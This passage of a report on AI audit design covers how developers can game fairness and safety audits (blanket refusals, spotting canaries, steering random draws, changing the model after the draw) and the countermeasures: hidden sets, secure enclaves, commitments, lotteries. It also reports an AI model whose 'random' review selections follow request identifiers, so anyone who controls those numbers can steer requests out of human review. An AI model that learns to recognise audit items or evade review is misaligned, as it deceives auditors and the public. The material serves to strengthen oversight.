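| Ordinary | 2 of 400 | 0.5% | Certain | 2% |
| Hidden | 0 of 2,000 | 0% | About 41% | 0% |
| Hidden | 10 of 2,000 | 0.5% | About 50% | 2% |
| Hidden | About 85 of 2,000 | 4% | About 95% | 16% |
| Hidden | 220 of 2,000 | 11% | Almost certain | 37% |

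A developer that accepts a 50 per cent chance of passing needs to change only ten answers. This is the same share of the answers as in the ordinary audit, so the canaries are no more likely to catch the developer. Even with no changes, the developer would pass about 41 per cent of the time, because 400 random items can't reliably detect an excess of one percentage point.

The theorem also applies only if the tolerance is larger than the safety margin. Here the auditor would have to tolerate a gap of at least 21 percentage points, which few fairness rules would allow. With a tolerance of 5 points, no number of changes satisfies the theorem's condition, because the developer can't reduce the gap below zero. Even a perfectly fair system would pass only about three times in four, so an auditor who wants a tolerance that tight needs a larger sample anyway.

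In the ordinary audit, the developer can look at the 400 items, change two answers and know that the gap will pass. Hiding the draw removes that certainty, so the developer has to either gamble on the draw or change many more answers to be safe. As with any random test, whether the gamble is worthwhile depends on the penalty for failing.

Using more candidates does little to make cheating easier to detect, because detection depends on the share changed. If the auditor uses 20,000 candidates instead of 2,000, the theorem's 220 changes become about 2,200, which is still 11 per cent. A larger audit set even helps a cheating developer in one respect, because luck has less influence on the result and the developer needs a smaller safety margin.

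### What the experiments found

Godinot and colleagues calculated how much effort cheating would take for models trained on three real data sets, which covered credit card defaults, reoffending and hate speech on Twitter. The audit set was half the candidate set. The simulated developer wanted to hide half of its model's unfairness and aimed for an 80 per cent chance of passing. The table shows three of the seven settings, each with 50 canaries.

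| Data and groups compared | True gap | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, hidden audit | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, by race | 0.164 | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit default, by gender | 0.028 | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 0.008 | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The researchers report that detection often roughly doubled, but most of the increase comes from their assumption that the developer would close the entire gap. They made this assumption because the tolerance was below the safety margin in all seven settings, so the theorem gave no usable number of changes. Closing the entire gap instead of half of it doubles the share of changed answers, which roughly doubles the chance of detection when that share is small.

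A developer who made fewer changes would be harder to catch. In the reoffending example, about 95 changes instead of 156 would narrow the gap enough to pass 80 per cent of the time, by the same bell-curve approximation as before. Fifty canaries would then detect the manipulation 75 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent in the ordinary audit and the published figure of 90 per cent. Hiding the test items therefore has a modest benefit in this case.

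The hate speech results show how much a small group helps a developer cheat. Only 8 per cent of the candidates belonged to the smaller group, so changing one answer in that group moved the gap a long way. The auditor can counter this by drawing equal numbers from both groups. Godinot and colleagues also suggest making the developer commit to its answers for the smaller group first, so that any later changes have to come from the larger group, where each one has less effect. They warn that this order must not reveal anything about the draw.

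### What canaries assume

In every row of these tables, the auditor uses canaries to detect tampering, so it must know how the system answers them. Godinot and colleagues suggest getting the answers from paid online volunteers or from the developer's public product. Volunteers can supply the right answer, but the system sometimes gets it wrong even without tampering, and the auditor would mistake that error for tampering. Using the public product avoids this problem if it runs the same system that is being audited.

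Another weakness is that the developer has the full list of candidates and may have logs of what its users have asked. If only 50 of 2,000 candidates appear in those logs word for word, they are probably the canaries. The developer can then answer them truthfully and alter its answers to others, so $q$ falls towards zero. The auditor could make the logs less informative by also sending many other candidates through the public product, from ordinary accounts over several months.

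Chatbots are harder to check with canaries than yes-or-no classifiers, because they can answer the same question differently on different days. Suppose a chatbot answers about 1 per cent of requests differently from one attempt to the next. With 50 canaries, an honest developer would then show at least one mismatch about 39 per cent of the time. The auditor would have to test each canary several times and ignore a few mismatches, which means using more canaries.

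Suppose the auditor of the invented chatbot uses this protocol to measure refusals. The developer can commit a refusal for every one of the 20,000 candidates, and no draw will produce a failure. Hiding the audit set doesn't help, because the developer knows which answer the auditor wants to each question. But a canary that the public chatbot is known to answer would expose the false refusal whenever the developer failed to recognise the canary. With $q = 0.8$, five such canaries would detect the blanket refusal more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

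### Private test sets and how they leak

Most auditors simply don't publish their test items. AILuminate, a safety test from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, has more than 24,000 prompts covering twelve kinds of hazard. MLCommons has released 1,200 of them as a demonstration set, so developers can see the style of the test without seeing the prompts that count toward their score.

Hiding test items is worthwhile because models may have been trained on published ones. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites work on GSM1k, a new set of school maths problems modelled on the public set GSM8k. Some models in the Phi and Mistral families scored up to 13 per cent lower on the new problems. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence that test data had leaked into the training of about half of the 31 models they examined.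 Much of this leakage is probably accidental, since developers train on text from all over the web, including published tests.

Using a private test set usually exposes it to the developer, because the developer's machines normally receive the prompts as plain text. Developers often promise not to log the prompts, and contracts can forbid training on them. Trask and colleagues point out that these promises may be broken even if everyone is sincere, because a prompt saved in the wrong log can end up in later training data. An auditor has almost no way to check whether this has happened, and one that uses the same prompts on ten companies' models has to trust all ten.

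The auditor can also reveal test items in its report. The developer of the invented chatbot saw 19 failed requests in the draft, so the auditor should retire them before testing that chatbot again.

When test items are secret, outsiders can't look for faulty ones, and faulty items can hide large differences between models. On GSM8k, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors. Researchers later corrected faulty problems in the set, which they could find because the problems were public. On the corrected version, Llama made eight times as many errors as Claude, according to Cruz and Aji.

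Cruz and Aji propose to keep the items secret for a limited time, as the organisers of school science olympiads do. Developers would submit their models before anyone outside a small committee had seen the problems, and even the types of problem would be secret. The organisers would run every model in the same harness and then publish everything. They would also publish a hash of the encrypted problem set beforehand, so that anyone could later recompute it and check that the problems hadn't changed. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint.

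The hash would prove that the organisers didn't alter the problems after seeing the scores, but not that the problems were good or that nobody had leaked them. The plan is also weaker when developers won't hand over their models' weights. They would instead promise to keep a fixed version running on their own servers, which would receive the problems in readable form during the test. The organisers also need new problems for every test, because problems can't be reused once they are published.

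An auditor can also use hashes to publish a test's questions without revealing the answers, by releasing only a hash of each right answer. Anyone can then test a model on, say, dangerous chemistry by hashing its answers and comparing them with the published hashes. This works only if each question has one exact answer that is hard to guess. A yes-or-no question offers no protection, since an attacker can hash both words. If the right answer is one of 100,000 chemical names and each hash takes a second to compute, a single computer can try them all in 28 hours. Hashing the answers keeps dangerous information from the public but does little against gaming, because the developer can still read the questions and prepare for them.

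### Double-blind tests in secure enclaves

An auditor that had the model's weights could run the tests on its own computers without showing the developer any prompts. Developers seldom agree to this, because the weights are among their most valuable property. Trask and colleagues know of no leading company that has given an outside evaluator its weights in readable form to protect a test set.

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a way around this problem. It had let two outside organizations test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller language models, on a computer where neither side could read the other's material. The table shows how the parties divided the work.

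| Party | What it supplied | What the design hid from it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The model's weights and the code that runs it | The prompts and the model's responses |
| AVERI, the institute for independent AI audits | Unused AILuminate prompts from MLCommons, and staff to grade the responses | The weights |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context | The weights |

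The AILuminate prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. Only AVERI decrypted and graded its run, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the exchange.

The tests ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that runs agreed code on data the computer's operator can't read. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. Trask and colleagues describe the general procedure as follows.

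1. One party starts the enclave, usually at a cloud company. That party can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
2. The enclave produces a signed report with hashes of all the software it is running. The signature depends on a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. Each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to. It also includes a fresh random number in its request, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
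4. The developer sends its model to the enclave in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with its prompts.
5. Each party reviews the code that the other wants to run. The enclave runs it only after both have approved.
6. The enclave releases the results to whichever party the two have chosen, and then shuts down.

The fifth step is awkward because the code may be secret. Trask and colleagues let each party black out sensitive parts of its code. A program checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The auditor doesn't learn how the model works but can be fairly sure that the code won't copy the prompts.

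### What the parties still took on trust

The announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states without qualification that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The more careful technical report by Trask and colleagues lists several ways the pilot departed from the design, all of which required extra trust in Google.

The most important limitation is that some code ran without outside inspection or a check against the approved list. Gemini runs on some of Google's own software, and replacing it with open software would have taken too much engineering work. Any code that runs a model has to handle the prompts in readable form. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The model's software communicated with the rest of the enclave through a local connection inside the machine, which should make a leak harder but doesn't rule one out.

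Outsiders also couldn't fully confirm what the hashes stood for. Ideally, anyone could build the enclave's software from its public source code and get the same hash. The pilot's operating system has public source code, and outsiders have validated its build process, but they can't reproduce the individual builds because those include private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

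An enclave is designed so that the cloud company can't read the data unless it conspires with the chip's manufacturer. Auditors might reasonably accept this when the cloud company has no interest in the test. In this pilot the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model. Given the uninspected code and Google's role in verifying the signed report, a dishonest Google might have been able to read the prompts without the manufacturer's help. There is no sign that it did this, and the pilot still protected the prompts far better than a promise not to keep logs. But an auditor who wants protection from the developer should ask for another company's cloud and an independent check of the signed report.

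Both sides must trust the chip makers, because the lowest layers of software on the chip are closed and anyone who extracted the chip's secret could forge its signature. Trask and colleagues argue that these layers are the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't tamper with them to target one auditor. R²esPIR doesn't depend on special hardware, but the developer can read all the candidates.

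An enclave keeps the test items hidden from the developer, so repeated audits needn't use up the auditor's pool of tasks the way they do in Truong and colleagues' model. But the developer's code still processes each prompt inside the enclave, and it could detect one that looks like a test and answer more cautiously. The enclave also doesn't show that customers get the model that was tested.

A developer that can't see the prompts or the responses can't dispute a wrong grade. To help catch such errors, the auditor could reveal a few of the failures afterwards and retire those items, or have a second auditor grade a sample of the responses.

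The pilot is much closer to a real audit than the previous attempt in 2024, when Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute tried PySyft with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology data set. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that trial gave useful feedback but did not protect any real secrets.

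Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took the most effort. The encryption adds less than 5 per cent to the computing work, so computing power is not the main obstacle to wider use. Model size is a harder technical problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip, but the largest models need many, and the team has not yet extended the enclave across multiple chips.

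## Choosing the test jointly or by public lottery

When the auditor keeps the test items secret, the developer has to trust that the auditor chose them fairly. An auditor that wants a particular verdict can choose items that produce it. One that hopes for more work from the developer could choose easy items, and one that wants headlines could choose requests it has already seen the chatbot answer.

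An auditor can also bias a test without meaning to. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) criticises Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for AI models, because its organisers kept only questions that five particular models had failed. Suppose models A and B each answer half of all possible questions correctly, independently of each other. On a test containing only questions that A failed, A scores zero and B about 50 per cent, although they are equally good.

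The developer shouldn't choose the test alone either, since it would pick one it expects to pass. The table compares three ways to divide the choice.

| Who decides | How someone could still steer the choice | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| One side proposes tests and the other selects | The proposer leaves out tests it dislikes, or the selector picks the one that suits it | A pool that both sides accept, and selection by lot |
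| Both sides contribute to a random draw | The last side to reveal its contribution walks away | Commitments, and a penalty for refusing to reveal |
| An outside lottery | Someone chooses the lottery after seeing the results | One named future draw, and a fixed rule for reading it |

### When one side proposes and the other selects

Having one party propose the tests and the other choose among them does not stop a developer from gaming an audit. This method works when one child cuts a cake and another chooses a piece, because a child who cuts unevenly gets the smaller piece, but a developer that proposes only tests it can pass faces no such penalty. In the earlier example, the developer had prepared its chatbot for six of ten configurations. If it draws up the list, it can offer only those six and pass whichever ones the auditor selects. If the auditor lists all ten and the developer selects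 three, it can pick three it prepared for and also pass.

Selecting by lot from a pool that both sides have accepted is safer, and R²esPIR uses its candidate set this way. The developer still needs a right to object, because some items will be faulty or irrelevant to the product, but it can also use objections to game the audit. If it can strike two of the ten configurations, it will strike two that it hasn't prepared for, which raises its chance of passing a random draw of three from 17 to 36 per cent. The auditor should therefore ask for a reason for each objection, settle all objections before the draw, and publish how many it accepted.

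### A draw that neither side can steer

Suppose the parties number the ten configurations from 0 to 9. The developer secretly picks the digit 7 and the auditor picks 5. Each publishes a commitment to its digit, and once both commitments are public, each reveals the digit. The sum is 12, and its last digit selects configuration 2. If the developer's digit is $a$ and the auditor's is $b$, the selected configuration is

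$$s = (a+b) \bmod 10$$

If the auditor picks its digit at random, every configuration is equally likely, whatever the developer picked. The same is true if the developer picks at random, so neither side has to trust the other. Without commitments, whichever side announced its digit second could choose the one that gave the test it wanted.

A party can commit to its digit by publishing a hash of the digit combined with a long random string, so that nobody can find the digit by hashing all ten possibilities. To draw 400 requests from a pool of 20,000, the parties commit to long numbers instead of digits and feed the sum into an agreed program that selects the requests.

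The developer can still cheat by copying the auditor's commitment and publishing it as its own. When the auditor reveals its digit and random string, the developer repeats them. The sum is then twice the auditor's digit, so its last digit is always even, and the developer needs to prepare for only five configurations. Requiring each side to include its own name in the message it hashes prevents this.

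The last side to reveal also has the advantage of learning the result first. Suppose the developer reveals last and has prepared for six of the ten configurations, and the parties start again whenever someone fails to reveal. If the developer dislikes the result, it can withhold its digit and blame a computer fault. Being able to do this once raises its chance of getting a test it has prepared for from 60 to 84 per cent, and twice raises it to 94 per cent. An auditor that revealed last could do the same to get a harder test. If the other side's digit alone decided the test after a refusal, the last to reveal could still choose between two tests.

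A better rule is that the auditor reveals first, and a developer that then refuses to reveal fails the audit. The auditor gains nothing by refusing, since it hasn't seen the developer's digit. The developer can leave a sealed copy of its digit and string with a notary beforehand, in case a genuine fault prevents it from revealing them.

The draw is also useless if the developer can change the chatbot afterwards. If the developer learns on Monday that the test will be in Welsh and hands over the chatbot on Friday, it has four days to train the chatbot to refuse in Welsh. The following order of steps prevents these problems.

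1. The parties agree on a numbered list of configurations, the grading rule, the pass mark and the rule that turns a number into a test.
2. The developer freezes the system and publishes a hash that covers the model's weights, the system prompt and the filter settings.
3. Each side picks a random number and publishes a commitment to it that includes its own name and the date of the audit.
4. The auditor reveals its number.
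5. The developer reveals its number, or fails the audit.
6. Both sides check the numbers against the commitments and work out which test to run.
7. The auditor confirms that the frozen system is still in place and starts the test at once.

The last step requires the auditor to compute the hash on the machine that runs the test. If the answers come from developer servers that the auditor can't inspect, the auditor has to trust the developer's claim that nothing has changed.

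### Letting a public lottery decide

A two-party draw protects the developer and the auditor from each other, but it doesn't protect the public if the two collude. They could secretly agree on their numbers or repeat the draw until they liked the result. A public lottery prevents this if they announce beforehand which draw they will use.

Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) point out in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* that anyone able to rig a lottery would normally have a more profitable use for that power. They also suggest randomness beacons, which are services that publish a random string at regular intervals. In either case, the parties must first fix the model and the grading rule, then name one future result and the exact rule for turning it into an audit set. If a developer could choose the lottery afterwards, it could pick one whose result suited it. A developer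 with a one-in-six chance of passing on any single draw would pass about 60 per cent of the time if it could choose among five lotteries.

Because the result is public, the developer can also look up the audit set. It can then recognise those questions when they reach its servers, even if they come from an anonymous account. The auditor can avoid this by combining the lottery with a commitment. Before the lottery, it commits to a secret number. Afterwards it adds the lottery result to that number, uses the sum to draw the audit set, and reveals the number only when the test is over. The auditor can't steer this draw because it fixed its number too early, and the developer can't work out the audit set in advance. (An auditor that wants to help the developer could still pass the number on.)

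### How arms inspectors choose among identical devices

Inspectors of nuclear warheads have a similar problem with their measuring equipment. The host country fears that a device will reveal the country's weapon designs, while the inspector fears that it will display false results. Each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private, but only one can be.

*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) proposes that the two sides design the measuring device together and that the host check several copies. The inspector then picks one copy at random for the measurement and takes one or more others home for inspection. Any remaining copies stay under joint seal as spares. The host can accept whichever copy the inspector uses because it has checked them all, but it can't know which one to tamper with.

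Suppose the host supplies $k$ devices and has tampered with one. The inspector uses one and opens all the others. The cheat succeeds only if the inspector happens to use the altered device, so

$$P(\text{cheat succeeds}) = \frac{1}{k}$$

If the host alters two or more devices, the inspector is certain to open at least one of them. With ten devices, the host therefore gets away with cheating at most one time in ten.

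Opening fewer devices is cheaper, but it gives the host reason to alter more of them. If the inspector uses one of ten devices and opens only one other, the host's best strategy is to alter five, which gives it a 28 per cent chance of cheating undetected. If the inspector opens three others, the host's best strategy is to alter two, and its chance falls to 13 per cent.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a variant in which the inspector supplies $n$ copies, the host takes apart all but two to check them, and the parties use the remaining two interchangeably. The paper puts the chance of undetected tampering at $2/[n(n-1)]$, or about 2 per cent for ten copies. This is the chance that, if two copies were altered, the host leaves exactly those two intact. The formula understates the risk if one altered copy is enough, as it might be if the inspector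 has hidden a transmitter in it, because a single altered copy escapes inspection with probability $2/n$, or 20 per cent for ten copies.

Inspectors can also randomise which piece of equipment goes with which warhead. *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015) describes a protocol in which the host says that 25 items are identical to a reference item. The host prepares 26 films, each carrying a negative image of the warhead, and the inspector then decides at random which film goes behind which item. The films are in effect commitments, because the host makes them before it knows the inspector's choice. Radiation through a matching item cancels the negative and leaves a plain grey film, so the inspector learns that the items match without seeing the design. To hide one fake, the host would need to make a film for it, and the inspector would have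 to put that film behind the fake by chance, so the host has a 96 per cent chance of being caught.

The choice of measurement can be random too. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, tested a neutron beam on harmless metals that stood in for plutonium. They built a box-shaped fake that gave the same reading as the genuine cylinder when the beam hit it head-on. Turning both objects by 45 or 90 degrees exposed the difference. A host that knew the angle in advance could build a fake to suit it, so the researchers want inspectors to choose angles at random during the visit. Their experiment used fixed angles for simplicity.

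The probability of $1/k$ holds only if the devices share one design and the host cannot influence which one the inspector uses. The inspector must also guard the chosen device until the measurement, which MacArthur and colleagues describe as extremely difficult inside the host's building. They assume that both countries want the treaty to succeed, and they admit that the practicalities of random selection "are not well understood".

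Actual treaty practice gave the host more opportunity to tamper. Under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors who brought equipment had to send it 30 days ahead and leave it in a host-controlled building between uses, according to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024). Random selection of sites, dates and items is better established. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists it among inspectors' usual methods.

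Copies of an AI model are easier to compare than copies of a machine, since identical files have identical hashes. But the chosen copy is harder to guard, because a developer can replace a model on a remote server in moments. The ten test configurations are not interchangeable, so checking nine of them would not reveal that a chatbot answers dangerous requests only in the tenth.

Test items in a large pool are more like the arms inspector's devices. Wohnig and colleagues propose that the people who write a test publish hashes of its questions and answers in advance, then show a random sample of them to other reviewers. If an auditor slipped ten unfair items into a set of 400, reviewers who examined 40 at random would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing at least one. The hashes would keep the auditor from replacing the remaining items afterwards.

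### Checking the developer's own results

Couteau and colleagues also show how the developer can do most of the work in an audit without the auditor having to trust its figures. The developer makes a claim, for instance that its chatbot complies with 4 per cent of dangerous requests, and an auditor with a small budget then checks it.

The auditor sets two tolerances, $\varepsilon_c$ and $\varepsilon_f$. It wants to accept a claim whose error is at most $\varepsilon_c$ and reject one whose error exceeds $\varepsilon_f$. It may accept or reject a claim whose error falls between the two. The tolerance gap is $g = \varepsilon_f - \varepsilon_c$. If the auditor accepts errors of up to one percentage point and rejects errors above six points, $g$ is 0.05. The simplest version of the check has five steps.

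1. The parties fix the model, the grading rule and a generator, which is a program that turns random numbers into test requests.
2. A lottery result determines the random numbers. Anyone can now reconstruct the audit set.
3. The developer runs the model on the whole set and submits a grade for every reply.
4. The auditor checks that the average grade is close to the claim.
5. The auditor picks a few requests at random, runs and grades them itself, and compares the results with the developer's.

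The number of requests the developer must evaluate grows as $1/g^2$, as usual for a random sample, but the number the auditor must recheck grows only as $1/g$. Unless the sample is unrepresentative, a developer whose claim should be rejected can pass the fourth step only by falsifying more than $g/4$ of its grades, so each recheck has at least a $g/4$ chance of finding a false grade.

The table applies the paper's formula for the developer's sample, allowing a 5 per cent chance of an unlucky sample. For the auditor, it gives the number of rechecks needed to find a false grade 95 per cent of the time.

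| Tolerance gap | Requests the developer evaluates | Requests the auditor evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2,952 | 119 |
| 5 points | 11,805 | 239 |
| 2 points | 73,778 | 598 |

These samples are large partly because the formula has to work for any failure rate. An auditor needs fewer requests when the rate is near zero, and a sample that grows as $1/g$ is enough to test a claim of no failures. Couteau and colleagues prove that the auditor's share can't in general grow more slowly than $1/g$.

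Any number of auditors can also check the same results from the developer, each running a few hundred evaluations of its own. At a gap of 5 points, testing ten claims takes a sample of 19,173 requests, only about 60 per cent more than testing one. But each auditor must keep secret which replies it will recheck until the developer has submitted its grades. Otherwise the developer could grade those replies honestly and falsify the rest.

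This method detects false grades but not false answers. A developer that hosts the chatbot could look up the public audit set and make its server refuse every request on it, and the submitted grades would still match the auditor's rechecks. Couteau and colleagues assume that the model stays fixed, and they acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover a developer that changes the model after learning the audit set. The paper is purely theoretical, so nobody yet knows how the method would work in a real audit.

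### When the graders disagree

A developer and an auditor can read the same reply and honestly disagree about whether it is dangerous. To allow for this, Couteau and colleagues suppose that the two graders may differ by any amount on a share $\rho$ of requests and by at most $\gamma$ on the rest, with scores from 0 to 1. Their average disagreement is then at most

$$\kappa = \rho + (1-\rho)\gamma$$

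The method works if $g > 2\kappa$. Disagreement can make an honest claim look wrong by an extra $\kappa$ and a false claim look closer to the truth by the same amount, which reduces the auditor's usable gap from $g$ to $g - 2\kappa$.

With pass-or-fail grades, $\gamma$ is zero and $\kappa$ is the share of replies on which the graders may disagree. If they disagree on eight replies in 400, $\kappa$ is 0.02 and the tolerance gap has to exceed four points, which is very coarse for a chatbot with a pass mark of 5 per cent. A gap of six points would leave only two usable points, and both sides would need roughly nine times as many evaluations as they would if the graders always agreed.

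In this case, even an honest developer will have some mismatched grades, so the auditor can't reject the claim just because it finds one. Instead, the developer states the total number of failures and how many are in each half of the audit set. The auditor then picks a half at random, and the developer divides that half's count in the same way. This continues until one reply remains, which the auditor grades. If the total is false, at least one half must contain some of the error at each stage. The auditor repeats the process many times and rejects the claim if mismatches are too frequent.

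The result certifies the failure rate as measured by the developer's grader, so a lenient grader would still make the rate look low. The method also assumes a known limit on disagreement, $\kappa$, which the parties would have to estimate separately, perhaps by both grading the same random sample of replies before the audit.

### What generated test requests leave out

An auditor can use a lottery in this way only if a program generates the test requests. The certified failure rate therefore applies to generated requests and may not apply to requests from real people. The two failure rates can differ by up to $\tau$, the total variation distance between the distributions of generated and real requests. Couteau and colleagues offer no way to measure $\tau$ and note that measuring it may take a lot of data.

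Small groups make this much worse. If a group accounts for a share $\beta$ of the generated requests, and $\beta$ is larger than $\tau$, the failure rate within that group can be wrong by as much as

$$\frac{2\tau}{\beta-\tau}$$

With $\tau = 0.02$ and a group that makes up 10 per cent of requests, the possible error is 50 percentage points. To learn how the chatbot treats Welsh speakers, an auditor should therefore use a generator that produces Welsh requests directly, and check its output against real Welsh requests.

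The auditor can instead use real requests, such as ones from a sealed sample of live traffic, but it must then collect the full $1/g^2$ sample itself. Couteau and colleagues prove that, except for rates close to 0 or 100 per cent, no help from the developer can reduce the number of requests needed. The auditor still saves on running and grading, which may be the expensive part if experts have to read the replies.

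### AI agents asked to choose at random

Auditors increasingly use AI models to read transcripts and grade replies, and might also ask them to pick which cases to examine. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, October 2026) tested this kind of selection. The researchers gave four models one customer request at a time and told them to send about 1 per cent to a human reviewer, chosen at random and regardless of content. Most requests carried an identifier, a long number unrelated to the customer's question.

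OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol came close to the right rate, but its choices were predictable. In the first large test, it selected nine of 1,008 requests, including five of the six whose identifiers fell in the lowest 1 per cent of possible values. In a second test with 1,008 new requests, it selected 17 of the 18 with identifiers in that range and none of the other 990. The other three models each selected between zero and four requests in the first test, so they hardly carried out the policy.

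A reviewer who checked only the selection rate would have found nothing wrong with GPT-6 Sol. But anyone who knew the rule and controlled the identifiers could keep a request from review by giving it a high number. In an AI audit, the developer could do this, since its own systems often number the records an auditor receives.

Many computer systems use identifiers that begin with the time of creation, so records created on the same day start with nearly the same digits. When Ezaki and colleagues used such identifiers without hyphens, GPT-6 Sol selected 37 of 48 requests for review at a target of 1 per cent and none at a target of 0.5 per cent. With hyphens, it selected none at either target.

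Using several models may not solve the problem. In a separate task where agents decided whether to join a group activity, GPT-6 Sol and two of Google's Gemini models made the same choice for the same identifier more than 90 per cent of the time. Independent choices would have matched about half the time. Two automated auditors from different companies could therefore overlook the same cases.

Telling the models not to use the identifier or any other part of the request didn't help much either, as they then selected nothing. Supplying a random number with each request worked far better. All four models followed the number in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases and selected all six requests whose numbers marked them for review.

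The exact rules may not hold. Ezaki and colleagues used invented requests and mostly a single wording of the instructions, and 21 of their 89 advance predictions failed. They also didn't test anyone trying to avoid review. Still, an auditor has little reason to leave the draw to an AI agent when a few lines of ordinary code can make it. The code can combine a lottery result with the auditor's secret number to produce random numbers that the developer can't predict or influence.

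## When different test configurations can stand in for one another

A fair draw gives a fair result only if the configurations can stand in for one another. The earlier example of a chatbot with ten test configurations assumed that all ten measured the same property and were equally difficult. Real configurations are often much less alike. On one well-known test, changing only the harness moved a model's score from 17.5 to 98 per cent.

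### Three meanings of "equivalent"

Calling two test configurations equivalent may mean that they measure the same property, are equally difficult, or are equally noisy. Any of these can hold without the others. If a chatbot scores 95 per cent on both a refusal test and an arithmetic test, the tests are equally difficult for it but measure different properties. A refusal test in Welsh may measure the same property as one in English but be harder. A test of 100 requests drawn at random from a pool is as difficult on average as a test of 400 from the same pool, but its standard error is twice as large.

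Statisticians have a stricter idea, exchangeability. Suppose $X_1, \dots, X_k$ are the scores a model will get under configurations numbered 1 to $k$. The scores are exchangeable if renumbering the configurations would not change anyone's predictions, or formally if

$$(X_1,\dots,X_k) \overset{d}{=} (X_{\pi(1)},\dots,X_{\pi(k)})$$

for every reordering $\pi$, where the symbol in the middle means "has the same joint probability distribution as". Exchangeable configurations are equally difficult and equally noisy, as far as anyone can predict. They needn't measure the same property, since unrelated tests can produce the same spread of scores, so the auditor has to establish that from their content.

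Whether scores are exchangeable depends on what people know. If an auditor numbers ten configurations at random and hides the list, the scores are exchangeable for everyone else, even if number 4 is very hard. This is why the score from a random draw is an unbiased estimate of the model's average over the whole pool. But the verdict depends on the configuration actually drawn, so a developer can be unlucky and get number 4.

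### What one random draw does to a pass mark

Suppose a model averages 70 across a large pool of configurations, with a standard deviation of 5, and the pass mark is 65. If its scores follow a bell curve, the chance that it passes under one randomly drawn configuration is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{70-65}{5}\right) = \Phi(1) \approx 84\%$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its mean. The mean of four independent draws has a standard deviation of only $5/\sqrt{4} = 2.5$, so the chance rises to $\Phi(2)$, or about 98 per cent. A weaker model that averages 60 passes 16 per cent of the time with one draw and 2 per cent with four.

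If the auditor draws a single configuration, about one good model in six fails, even though its developer has nothing to fix. About one weak model in six passes, and a developer who submits a weak model four times has a 50 per cent chance of passing at least once. Luck also reduces the reward for improving a model. Raising a model's score from 60 to 70 increases its chance of passing by 68 percentage points if the auditor draws one configuration, and by 95 points if the auditor averages four.

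An auditor who knows why the scores vary can do better still. Suppose half the configurations include a coding tool, and every model scores 8 points lower with the tool. The good model then averages 74 without the tool and 66 with it. If its standard deviation within each half is 3, its overall mean and standard deviation are still 70 and 5. The table compares five designs, again using the bell curve as an approximation.

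| Design | Standard deviation of the result | Model averaging 70 passes | Model averaging 60 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One configuration | 5.0 | 84% | 16% |
| Mean of four, all from one half chosen by lot | 4.3 | 88% | 12% |
| One configuration, with the score adjusted for the tool | 3.0 | 95% | 5% |
| Mean of four from the whole pool | 2.5 | 98% | 2% |
| Mean of four, two from each half | 1.5 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

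Four configurations from the same half are little better than one, because they share the feature that matters most. An auditor who writes four prompts but runs them all in the same harness may have this problem. Stratified sampling, which draws a fixed number from each half, takes no more work than drawing four at random and removes the largest source of chance variation.

### Equating, as exam boards do it

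Exam boards have the same problem, because they write new questions for each test date so that nobody benefits from having seen the old ones. Kolen (1988), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*, describes two students competing for a scholarship who take different versions, or forms, of a test. If one of them had the easier form, that student's higher score may reflect only the easier questions. Test developers try to match the forms in content and statistical properties, but some difference in difficulty always remains, and equating adjusts the scores to remove it.

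The usual linear method treats two scores as equivalent if they are equally many standard deviations from the mean of their own form. If $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the means of the two forms for the same group of people, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations, a score of $x_2$ on the second form corresponds to

$$x_1 = \frac{s_1}{s_2}\,(x_2 - \bar{x}_2) + \bar{x}_1$$

on the first. In Kolen's example the means are 72 and 77 and the standard deviations are 9 and 10. A score of 77 on the second form then converts to 72, a score of 87 to 81, and a score of 67 to 63. The second form is easier throughout, by 4 points near the bottom of that range and 6 near the top.

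This adjusts only for difficulty. Kolen stresses that no formula can make scores interchangeable if the forms cover different material. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) likewise uses "equating" for alternate forms of a single test and "linking" for relating the scores of distinct tests.

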